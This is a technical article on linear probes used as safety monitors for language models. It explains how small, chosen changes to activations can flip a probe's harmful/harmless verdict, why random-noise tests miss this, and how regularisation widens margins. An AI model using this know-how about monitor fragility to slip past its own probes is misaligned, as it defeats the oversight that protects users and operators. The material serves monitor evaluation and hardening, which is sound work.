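# Small margins in linear probes: how slight changes to activations flip a safety monitor's verdict

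## What a linear probe is and how far its verdict is from flipping

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and sorts it into one of two classes. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent. AI companies now also use them as safety monitors, running a probe alongside a large language model to give each conversation a verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless". The verdict depends on which side of a flat boundary the model's internal state falls. Some states are so close to the boundary that a typing error, a synonym or a rounded number moves them across it. The distance to the boundary has an exact formula with a short derivation.

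### Activations, scores and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, a vector that usually has several thousand entries. Researchers have to choose which layer to read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

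The probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Subtracting the threshold gives the score:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the vector of weights, w·x is the weighted sum and b is minus the threshold. A positive score means one verdict, say "harmful", and a negative score means the other. The activations that score zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to w that divides the space of activations in two.

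A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, fitting a logistic regression to one layer's activations. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 1.5 becomes 82%. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Giving the wrong label a probability of 60% results in a penalty of 0.9, and giving it 99% results in a penalty of 4.6. An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the total penalty. Each example pushes w along its own activation, in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly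 with high confidence therefore barely change w, while those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it change w the most.

The training sets for probes are small by language model standards. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless.

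A conversation has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the probe needs a way to pool them. The simplest is to average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the mean-pooled linear probe as the average of w·x over all tokens, which is the same as applying w once to the average activation. The geometry of a single activation therefore also applies to the average, but in a text of 500 tokens, a change to one token's activation moves the average by only 1/500 of that change. This makes a small local disturbance less likely to flip the verdict, but the probe can also miss a short dangerous passage. Cunningham and colleagues found that mean-pooled probes do worse on long inputs, where harmless text dilutes such a passage.

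Google runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses activation probes to detect AI agents that cheat at a task to collect its reward, for instance by exploiting bugs or stealing the answer key.

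Linear probes are attractive as monitors because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a multiplication and an addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues put the computational saving for their own probes at six orders of magnitude. Goodfire argues that agents produce so much text that using a second language model to judge all of it would be slow and prohibitively expensive.

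### Setting the threshold

Training produces a value of b, but an operator can change it. Training data often holds equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, while real traffic is almost all harmless, so a threshold that looks balanced in training can flag many innocent users. Operators therefore tend to choose a maximum false-alarm rate first. They run the probe over a large set of ordinary conversations and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues allow a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

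Kramár and colleagues instead pick the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. They state the threshold as a probability, but because the sigmoid is always increasing, this is equivalent to a threshold on the trained score. For example, a probability above 90% corresponds to a score above ln 9, or about 2.2. The change in threshold can be included in b, so the formula for f(x) keeps the same form.

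### The margin

Take an activation x and add a perturbation r, meaning any change to its entries. The new score is

f(x + r) = w·(x + r) + b = f(x) + w·r

Only the part of r that lies along w makes a difference. To bring the score to zero, the perturbation must satisfy w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·r can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖, where ‖·‖ stands for the ordinary length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). So every perturbation that reaches the boundary has a length of at least

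|f(x)| / ‖w‖

This is the margin. A perturbation of exactly that length reaches the boundary only if it points straight along w, and that fixes it completely:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give this formula in *DeepFool*, a paper on image classifiers, and note that it moves x perpendicularly onto the boundary. Moving any further in that direction changes the verdict on the example, which is a flip. By the same inequality, a perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖. The worst-case perturbation of that length changes the score by the full amount towards the wrong verdict. The margin for a whole dataset is the smallest distance to the boundary among the examples that the probe classifies correctly.

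Suppose, for example, that activations have 4,096 entries and that one activation has length 100. The probe's weight vector w has length 0.5. The weighted sum is 5.5 and the threshold is 4, so the score is 1.5 and the verdict is "harmful". The margin is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, which is 3% of the activation's length. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −1.5w / 0.25, or −6w. If all the weights have the same size, each is about 0.0078, and each entry of the activation has to shift by about 0.047, compared with a typical entry of about 1.56. This small shift is enough because of its direction, and a random change of length 3 would almost always move the score far less.

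A probe's output probability is a poor guide to this distance. If w and b are multiplied by ten, the score in the example rises from 1.5 to 15, and the probability of harm goes from 82% to 99.99997%. But the length of w also rises, from 0.5 to 5, so the distance is still 15 / 5 = 3. The boundary has not moved, and every example gets the same verdict as before. This matters in practice because the length of w depends partly on how long the optimiser ran. When a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression can always lower its training loss a bit more by making w longer.

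The units of a margin can also be misleading. Some probes, including those trained in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), first rescale every entry of the activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights then apply to the rescaled entries. To get a margin in the units of the model's own activations, one has to divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation before computing the length of w.

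Moving the threshold changes all the margins at once. In the example, raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the harmful activation's score to 0.5 and shrinks its margin from 3 to 1, while the margin of a harmless activation with a weighted sum of 3 grows from 2 to 4. In general, raising the threshold by t subtracts t/‖w‖ from the margin of every example that stays above it and adds the same amount to the margin of every example that was already below. A strict limit on false alarms pushes the threshold up, which makes "harmless" verdicts steadier but shrinks the margins of the harmful examples that are still flagged.

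A small margin is sometimes appropriate. If a request is borderline between harmful and harmless, a small change to it should change the verdict. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) account for this by comparing the trained classifier with an ideal one that always gives the right answer. They assume that both are linear, with boundaries through the origin, and that both agree on an input x. They prove that if x lies farther from the ideal boundary than from the trained one, some perturbation barely longer than the trained classifier's margin will flip its verdict without changing the right answer. A monitor's margin should therefore be compared with the distance at which a person would change their mind.

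### Where a perturbation can enter

In the derivation, r can be any vector, but whether anyone can produce a given r depends on where the change enters the computation.

The most direct way to flip a probe's verdict is to change the activation itself, and the margin formula applies exactly to such changes. Ordinary users can't change activations directly. The company that serves the model changes them unintentionally all the time, because the same model on the same text produces slightly different numbers depending on how many requests the hardware processes together and what numerical precision it uses. Researchers also change activations deliberately, adding chosen vectors to see how large a change flips the probe's verdict.

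A change to the token embeddings enters earlier, before the first layer. The layers in between can stretch or shrink it before the probe reads the result, so the score no longer responds linearly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapt the formula by replacing w with the gradient of the score, the vector that gives its rate of change with respect to each input number, and dividing by the gradient's length. The result is an approximation that holds only for small changes. Petersen and Zech show that the same formula is exact for piecewise linear networks as long as the perturbation stays inside one piece, but language models are not quite networks of that kind. Feeding a model altered embeddings requires control of the software that runs it, so only the developer, the company hosting the model, or anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can do it.

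Anyone who can type can change the text. This is also the coarsest way in, since text has no half-steps: replacing a word swaps out a whole embedding and alters the activations at the positions after it. McKenzie and colleagues found a case where one word decided the matter. They had trained a probe to spot high-stakes conversations, and it flagged somebody who had gone out through emergency exit doors to pick up a food delivery and wondered whether that was very wrong. When they deleted "emergency", the verdict changed to low-stakes. (Theirs was an attention probe, which learns how much each token's score should count towards the total, so it is not strictly linear.)

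Also, rewording a conversation can produce only some of the possible changes to its activation. Quite possibly no rewording of the example conversation shifts its activation by −6w. The margin therefore guarantees only that a rewording that moves the activation by less than 3 cannot flip the verdict. One that moves it by 10 may or may not flip it. Researchers have defeated probes with deliberate attacks, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that such attacks often require access to the model's internals.

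### Why AUROC can stay high while verdicts flip

Papers on probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example (such as a harmful one) scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but nearly useless for tracking verdicts. For example, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves AUROC unchanged but flips the verdict on every example that was above the threshold by less than that amount.

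Scattered changes near the threshold also have little effect on AUROC. In a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, a threshold set at 1% false alarms has ten harmless examples above it. Suppose small perturbations push 20 harmful examples from just above the threshold to just below it, and each now scores lower than two harmless examples it used to outscore. Only 40 of the million harmful-harmless pairs would change order, so AUROC would fall by 0.00004. But the probe would miss 20 harmful examples that it used to catch, or 2% of all the harmful examples.

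Khatri measured something close to this on real probes for sentiment and spam, by comparing runs of the same model that differed only in how the hardware did the arithmetic. For probes that read the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mostly where rounding had led the model to write different text. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. Most of the flips didn't show up in overall accuracy either, because about as many verdicts flipped one way as the other. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they run at low false-alarm rates on harder data, where margins are smaller.

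The catch rate at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful examples that a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of the harmless ones. It can be low even when the AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a linear probe for falsification that has an AUROC of 0.979 but catches 18.9% of the positive cases at 1% false alarms. Both figures can hold because an AUROC of 0.979 means that a positive example outranks 97.9% of the negatives on average, while a 1% false-alarm rate requires it to outrank 99% of them. At 2% false alarms, the same probe catches 56.8%. So about 38% of the positive cases score between the two thresholds, and moving the threshold from one to the other flips the verdict on all of them.

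The pattern is milder for the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which average an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. Their best probe catches 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tried. They conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

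The catch rate also has a weakness, because it depends on a handful of examples. With 1,000 harmless test examples, the ten highest-scoring ones set the threshold. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues reject ordinary AUROC because it is unreliable at low false-alarm rates, and the catch rate at a single budget because it is too noisy. They instead use the area under the curve for false-alarm budgets from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically to give the strict budgets more weight. That is probably the better way to rank probes, but it does not count flips. To count them, Khatri recommends running the probe on the same examples under both conditions and reporting how many verdicts agree.

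## Handwritten digits: why a chosen perturbation does far more than a random one

Researchers studied small margins in image classifiers long before anyone used probes as safety monitors. A group that included Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy found that neural networks misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that networks have it because they are close to linear. Some had earlier suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear.

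"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of this on logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe. The classifier had to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 (blank) to 1 (ink). It got 1.6% of the images wrong. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction hurt the score most raised the error rate to 99%.

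The signs of the weights determine these directions. Suppose a positive score means "7". The worst change to a 7 lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. The worst change to a 3 does the reverse. So a single pattern, added to the 3s and subtracted from the 7s, was enough for the whole dataset. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

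Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits after each pixel shifts by 0.25. But the change is large when measured by its total length. Over 784 pixels, the length is 0.25 × √784 = 7, while a typical MNIST image has a length of only about 9.

### The worst case under two limits

Suppose first that the limit is on total length, so that ‖r‖ ≤ ε. As in the margin formula, the score can then fall by at most ε‖w‖₂. (The subscript 2 marks the ordinary length of a vector.)

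Now suppose instead that no single entry may change by more than ε, as in the digits experiment. The change in score is a sum of terms wᵢrᵢ, one for each entry. Each term is lowest when rᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes it −ε|wᵢ|. Over all d entries, the score falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The boundary is therefore within reach once every entry may change by |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. Since this is exact for logistic regression, the digits experiment doubles as a measurement of margins: 99% of the images were either wrong to begin with or had a score smaller in size than 0.25‖w‖₁.

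‖w‖₁ lies between ‖w‖₂ and √d‖w‖₂, and it reaches the maximum when all weights have the same size. In the earlier example with 4,096 equal weights, ‖w‖₁ is 64 × 0.5 = 32, so each entry must change by 1.5 / 32, or about 0.047, as before. If only one weight were nonzero, ‖w‖₁ would be 0.5 and the corresponding entry would have to change by 3. Petersen and Zech show that weight vectors pointing in random directions are much closer to the equal-weight case. As d grows, ‖w‖₁ almost always exceeds any fixed multiple of ‖w‖₂, so the change needed in each entry becomes tiny compared with the length of x.

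Goodfellow and colleagues put the same point in terms of the average size of a weight, m. The score can move by εmd, so in high dimensions many changes that are each too small to notice add up to a large one. (Other researchers dispute that high dimension is itself the cause of small margins.)

### Random changes mostly cancel

With equal weights, the worst-case perturbation of length 3 consists of 4,096 changes of 0.047, each of which moves the score by 0.00037. Every change has the sign that lowers the score, so together they bring it from 1.5 to zero, and a slightly longer perturbation of this kind flips the verdict. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. A sum of 4,096 random signs is typically about √4,096 = 64 away from zero, so the score moves by about 64 × 0.00037, or 0.02, and is as likely to rise as to fall.

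The weights don't have to be equal for this to work. Take a perturbation of length r in a random direction, and rotate the axes so that the first one lies along w. Only the perturbation's first coordinate now affects the score. The squares of all d coordinates add up to r², and no axis is special, so each square is r²/d on average. The first coordinate is therefore typically about r/√d, and the score moves by about

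r‖w‖ / √d

The worst-case perturbation of the same length moves the score by r‖w‖, √d times as far as a random one typically does. To move the score by 1.5, a random perturbation would typically need a length of about 3 × 64 = 192, nearly twice the length of the activation. Even then it would flip the verdict only about 16% of the time, because half of all random directions raise the score and many of the others don't lower it enough.

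Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that for linear classifiers, random robustness exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to √d. They define worst-case robustness as the average distance from the examples to the boundary. Random robustness is the greatest length at which noise still flips the classification no more than a chosen share of the time, averaged over the examples. If that share is 1%, the factor lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d, or between 20 and 68 for the probe with 4,096 entries. The probe's actual factor is about 28, because a 1% chance of a flip corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations and √4,096 / 2.33 is about 28.

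They also measured both kinds of robustness on real images scaled to length 1. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to keep examples away from its boundary. For telling 4s from 5s, the average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the random one was 0.97, about 12 times as large. For telling airplanes from cars in small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the distances were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24. Both ratios are very close to √d / 2.33.

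### A limit set by the distance between the classes

A worst-case distance of 0.08 is small compared with the distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72 on average. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's average margin depends instead on the distance between the average images of the two classes.

The argument is short when the classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally large. Let μ₁ be the mean of the positive class and μ₂ the mean of the negative class. The average margin in the positive class is (w·μ₁ + b) / ‖w‖, and in the negative class it is −(w·μ₂ + b) / ‖w‖. Averaging the two cancels b and leaves w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most

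‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / 2

No training method can beat this limit. The full theorem adds an allowance that grows with the error rate, since a useless classifier that gives every example the same verdict is perfectly stable. Half the distance between the means was 0.14 for the 4s and 5s and 0.06 for the airplanes and cars. Means can be this close even when individual images are far apart, because images within a class vary so much that averaging them removes most of what distinguishes the classes.

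Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are also slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can't detect the line's orientation, but it can add up all the pixels and classify every image correctly from brightness alone. For a 50 × 50 image with a brightness offset of 0.002 per pixel, this classifier's margin is 0.1, and removing the offset brings the image to the decision boundary. No other error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin on this task. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the orientation, and its margin doesn't depend on the offset.

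Curved boundaries also helped on the real digits. The best curved classifier had an average worst-case distance of 0.32 and a test error of 0.5%, compared with 0.08 and 7% for the linear classifier. But on airplanes and cars, none of the five classifiers had an average distance above 0.06, so using a more flexible classifier does not reliably solve the problem.

The limit also applies to linear probes, and anyone with labelled activations can compute it before training a probe. If the mean harmful activation and the mean harmless activation are 10 apart, no error-free probe can have an average margin above 5 on a balanced dataset.

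### One perturbation that works on most examples

A perturbation r changes every activation's score by the same amount, w·r. In the example, −6w lowers every score by 1.5, so a slightly longer step in that direction flips every "harmful" verdict with a margin of 3 or less. This is also why a single pattern was enough for the 3s and 7s.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains how a classifier can be vulnerable to universal perturbations, which work on most examples, and still look stable under random noise. In the paper's simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres lie a short distance on either side of a flat boundary. Although the balls overlap heavily, nearly every example is on the correct side of the boundary and at about the same small distance from it, because in high dimensions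 almost all of a ball's volume is close to the flat slice through its centre that runs parallel to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that a perturbation that pushes one example some distance past the boundary will also flip another random example of the same class, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows.

Random noise almost never finds these perturbations. Sutton and colleagues also prove that if an example is at distance ε from a flat boundary, and the noise comes from a ball of radius δ around it, the chance of a flip is at most

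½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

For the activation with a margin of 3, noise up to ten times that length would flip the verdict less than once in a billion tries.

Their experiments found the same pattern in neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found a worst-case perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the worst-case one, only 0.17% of the images flipped at least once. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. In two large networks that classify photographs made up of 150,528 numbers each, random perturbations up to ten times as long flipped only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images that had a worst-case perturbation.

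Random noise can reveal the weakness when there is no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues model this case with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, and the chance that a random perturbation changes the classification stays above zero in any dimension. If the half-balls are separated by any fixed distance, that chance falls towards zero exponentially as the dimension grows. A small margin is therefore enough to make a random test miss the weakness, though it gives little protection against a chosen perturbation.

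### What a noise test of a probe measures

Researchers have begun testing language-model probes with random noise. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to tell morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). The test adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the activation. The critical noise is the smallest σ in a fixed series at which the probe's accuracy drops below 60%.

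For a linear probe, this result follows from the margins. The noise shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the chance of a flip depends only on the margin divided by σ. That chance is 16% when σ equals the margin and 0.13% when σ is a third of it. If every example had the same margin and the probe made no errors without noise, accuracy would fall to 60% when σ was about four times the margin. In a later check, Reblitz-Richardson calculated the critical noise directly from the margins, without adding noise.

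The check compared three copies of the model that had been given different extra training. Their probes had almost the same peak accuracy, 74% or 75%, but the critical noise was 2.90 for the copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and 4.11 and 4.63 for the two trained on ordinary prose. A noise test can therefore reveal differences in margin that don't show up in accuracy. Correcting for the size of the activations removed about two-thirds of the gap in critical noise but didn't change the order of the three copies.

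The correction matters because a fixed amount of noise disturbs large activations less than small ones. In OLMo-2 1B, activations are about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones, and the late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise. After rescaling, the ratio was about 2. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, a model that sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks in every layer. Probes on both models reached a peak accuracy of 99.0%, but the average critical noise was 3.81 for OLMo-2 and 0.92 for OLMoE. OLMoE's subnetworks add a much weaker signal to the activations. A follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), used separate probes for six kinds of moral content. It again found OLMoE more fragile and, using a control for activation size, attributed the difference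 to scale.

Critical noise is also easy to mistake for the distance to the boundary, which is much shorter. OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 entries per activation, so noise of 3.81 per entry has a length of about 172. By the four-to-one rule above, the typical margin would be about 1, so a chosen perturbation less than a hundredth as long could flip the verdict. A noise test can rank probes that read the same layer and estimate how often random disturbances of a given size will flip them, but a probe that passes may still be flipped by a much shorter chosen perturbation. When noise is added directly to the activation, the margin formula gives that shorter length without sampling. When noise is added to the token embeddings, the layers between them and the probe make the boundary curved, so the flip rate no longer determines the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the verdict.

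## Tilted boundaries: how an accurate classifier ends up with a small margin, and what regularisation does

High dimension explains why a chosen perturbation changes a probe's score far more than a random one of the same length, but this doesn't show that high dimension makes margins small. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that small margins come from the angle at which the boundary meets the data. Training can tilt a boundary until it lies almost flat against the examples, with hardly any effect on accuracy. If they are right, a developer can widen small margins by changing how the classifier is trained.

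### Does adding dimensions shrink the margin?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes, one per pixel, add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score is also a sum over those pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes, doubling the number of pixels doubles both the perturbation's effect on the score and the weighted sum that the perturbation has to overcome.

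They tested this on the 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of them took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Enlarging an image also multiplies the length of its vector by about seven, so the perturbation stayed about as large relative to the image, and just as visible.

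They also built a task with 10,000-pixel images on which the classifier is not fragile. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. Reaching its boundary requires turning the whole right half grey, a change of length 35, and a person would also place the resulting image halfway between the classes.

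Tanay and Griffin also disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about the pattern that fooled the digit classifier. They think it is related to 3s and 7s, because it resembles the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

### How a boundary tilts

The simplest linear classifier assigns each example to the class whose mean is closer. Its weight vector points straight from one class mean to the other. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the weight vector of some other classifier. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that when the classes are equally large, the average distance from the examples to the boundary is

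½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ cos θ

with misclassified examples counted as negative distances. Half the distance between the means is the limit that Fawzi and colleagues found for error-free classifiers, and cos θ is the fraction of it that a classifier reaches. Their support vector machine for 4s and 5s had an average distance of 0.08 out of a possible 0.14, which corresponds to a tilt of somewhere between 50° and 60°.

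If the examples hardly vary in some direction and the two class means coincide in that direction, adding a large multiple of it to w barely changes any example's score. Nearly all the verdicts stay the same, but w gets much longer, so the distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖ shrinks. The 2016 paper describes bell-shaped data whose variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the verdict on only 0.2% of the examples. If the class means coincide in the low-variance direction, the tilt also cuts the average distance by 84%.

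Tanay and Griffin attribute the training of such accurate but fragile classifiers to overfitting. In the task with black and white halves, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% errors on new images. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training images tilted by 3°. Another, forced to fit every training image, reached 0% training error but tilted by 87°, and a barely visible perturbation could flip its verdicts. It relied on directions of small variance that happened to separate the noise images in the training set.

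Tanay and Griffin found a similar result with real digits when they trained seven classifiers on 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation. The tilt was 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest, so by the cosine formula the average distance fell to about an eighth. As the penalty weakened, tilting reduced the test error until an intermediate setting. After that, further tilting only improved the fit to the training images, and the test error rose.

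The two accounts conflict on whether dimension alone shrinks margins, and the results on enlarged digits support Tanay and Griffin. The test is limited, though, because enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels but little new information. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests how dimension can still matter. When data fill only a low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface, and a boundary that classifies points on the surface well can misclassify points just off it. Extra dimensions therefore give a boundary more ways to tilt, and training determines how far it tilts. In both accounts, random noise rarely pushes an input across the boundary, even when the boundary is close.

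A probe can tilt in many directions. A thousand training activations with 4,096 entries each span at most 1,000 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,096 directions in which the training data don't vary. These directions are fairly harmless because tilting along them doesn't help fit the training set, and Tanay and Griffin's digit classifiers never did so. The risk comes from directions in which the data vary a little, because that variance can be just enough for the probe to fit a few hard examples.

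### A two-feature example

Tilting isn't always a mistake, because a low-variance direction can carry real information. Suppose a probe reads two independent features. On the wide feature, harmful examples average +1 and harmless ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the narrow feature, the averages are +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The narrow feature separates the classes far better, with means 20 standard deviations apart instead of four, but the distance between those means is a hundred times smaller.

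A standard rule for choosing the weights is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of regularisation. When the features are independent, each feature's weight is its difference in means divided by the sum of its variance and λ. The weight is 2 / (0.25 + λ) for the wide feature and 0.02 / (0.000001 + λ) for the narrow one. With λ = 0, the weights are 8 and 20,000, so the probe relies almost entirely on the narrow feature. With λ = 0.01, they are 7.7 and 2.

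The table assumes bell-shaped data. Except in the column on catch rates, the threshold is halfway between the class means.

| λ | Tilt | Distance from class mean to boundary | Error | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Error after a worst-case perturbation of length 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89° | 0.010 | near 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.0001 | 87° | 0.05 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 14° | 0.97 | 2.2% | 95.4% | 2.9% |

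The unregularised probe performs best of the three on unperturbed data. A change of 0.01 in the narrow feature is ten standard deviations, so ordinary examples never come near the probe's boundary. But a perturbation doesn't have to resemble ordinary variation, and one of length 0.05, a tenth of the wide feature's standard deviation, flips practically every verdict.

Regularisation makes the probe less accurate, and the loss is easier to see under a strict false-alarm limit. With λ = 0.01 and the threshold halfway between the means, the probe flags 2.2% of harmless examples. To meet a 1% limit, the operator has to raise the threshold, which increases the share of harmful examples the probe misses from 2.2% to 4.6% and reduces the distance from the harmful mean to the boundary from 0.97 to 0.81. With a 0.1% limit, the probe would catch only 82% of harmful examples, compared with 97% for λ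 = 0.0001.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the perturbations the monitor will face. Adding independent noise with variance λ to each feature changes the covariance matrix from Σ to Σ + λI, so for bell-shaped data the rule gives the best linear classifier for inputs with that much noise. A λ of 0.0001 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At that noise level, the unregularised probe has an error of 15%, and the other two have errors of 1.3% and 2.2%. A developer who tunes λ on undisturbed data won't see these errors and will tend to choose too small a value.

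### Maximum-margin training

One remedy is to train for the margin directly. Harmful examples get the label y = +1 and harmless ones y = −1, so y f(x) is positive whenever the verdict is correct. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can scale them to give the nearest example y f(x) = 1. The margin of the dataset is then 1 / ‖w‖. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore the one with the shortest w for which every training example satisfies y f(x) ≥ 1.

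This maximises the smallest distance, which can leave the average distance tiny. That happened to the classifier that had to fit all the noise images, where a few hard examples determined the boundary for all the others. In the two-feature example, the wide feature alone puts about 2.3% of the examples on the wrong side. With a thousand training examples, any boundary that classifies all of them correctly therefore has to rely on the narrow feature, and even the best such boundary has a margin below 0.01.

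Practical support vector machines therefore allow errors. They minimise the total hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), plus a penalty on the length of w. An example adds nothing to the loss if y f(x) is at least 1, and its loss grows linearly as y f(x) falls below 1.

Tanay and Griffin later explained how the penalty affects the tilt. The score is the distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, so the length of w scales the distances used in the loss. When w is very long, only misclassified examples have a noticeable loss, and training reduces that loss even if doing so tilts the boundary strongly. When w is very short, every example counts equally, and minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average distance. A penalty on ‖w‖ moves training towards the second case. In experiments on all pairs of digits, with 3,000 training images per class, they found that the weakest penalties gave the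 lowest training error and the strongest gave the largest average distance. How badly a weakly regularised boundary tilted depended on how hard the digits were to tell apart, and 7s and 9s were harder to separate than 0s and 1s.

### Regularisation as protection against perturbations

For support vector machines, the link between the penalty and perturbations is exact. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an opponent who can move the training examples before the loss is computed. The opponent may divide the movement among the examples in any way, as long as the lengths of all the perturbations add up to at most c. Xu and colleagues prove that if no boundary separates the training data, minimising the worst hinge loss that this opponent can cause is the same as minimising

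c‖w‖ + total hinge loss on the original examples

Moving an example by a distance r lowers y f(x) by at most r‖w‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most that much. Perturbations with a total distance of c therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. The opponent can always reach this maximum because the data aren't separable, so at least one example is misclassified and already on the sloping part of the hinge loss. Moving only that example, by the full distance c in the direction that lowers y f(x) fastest, raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖.

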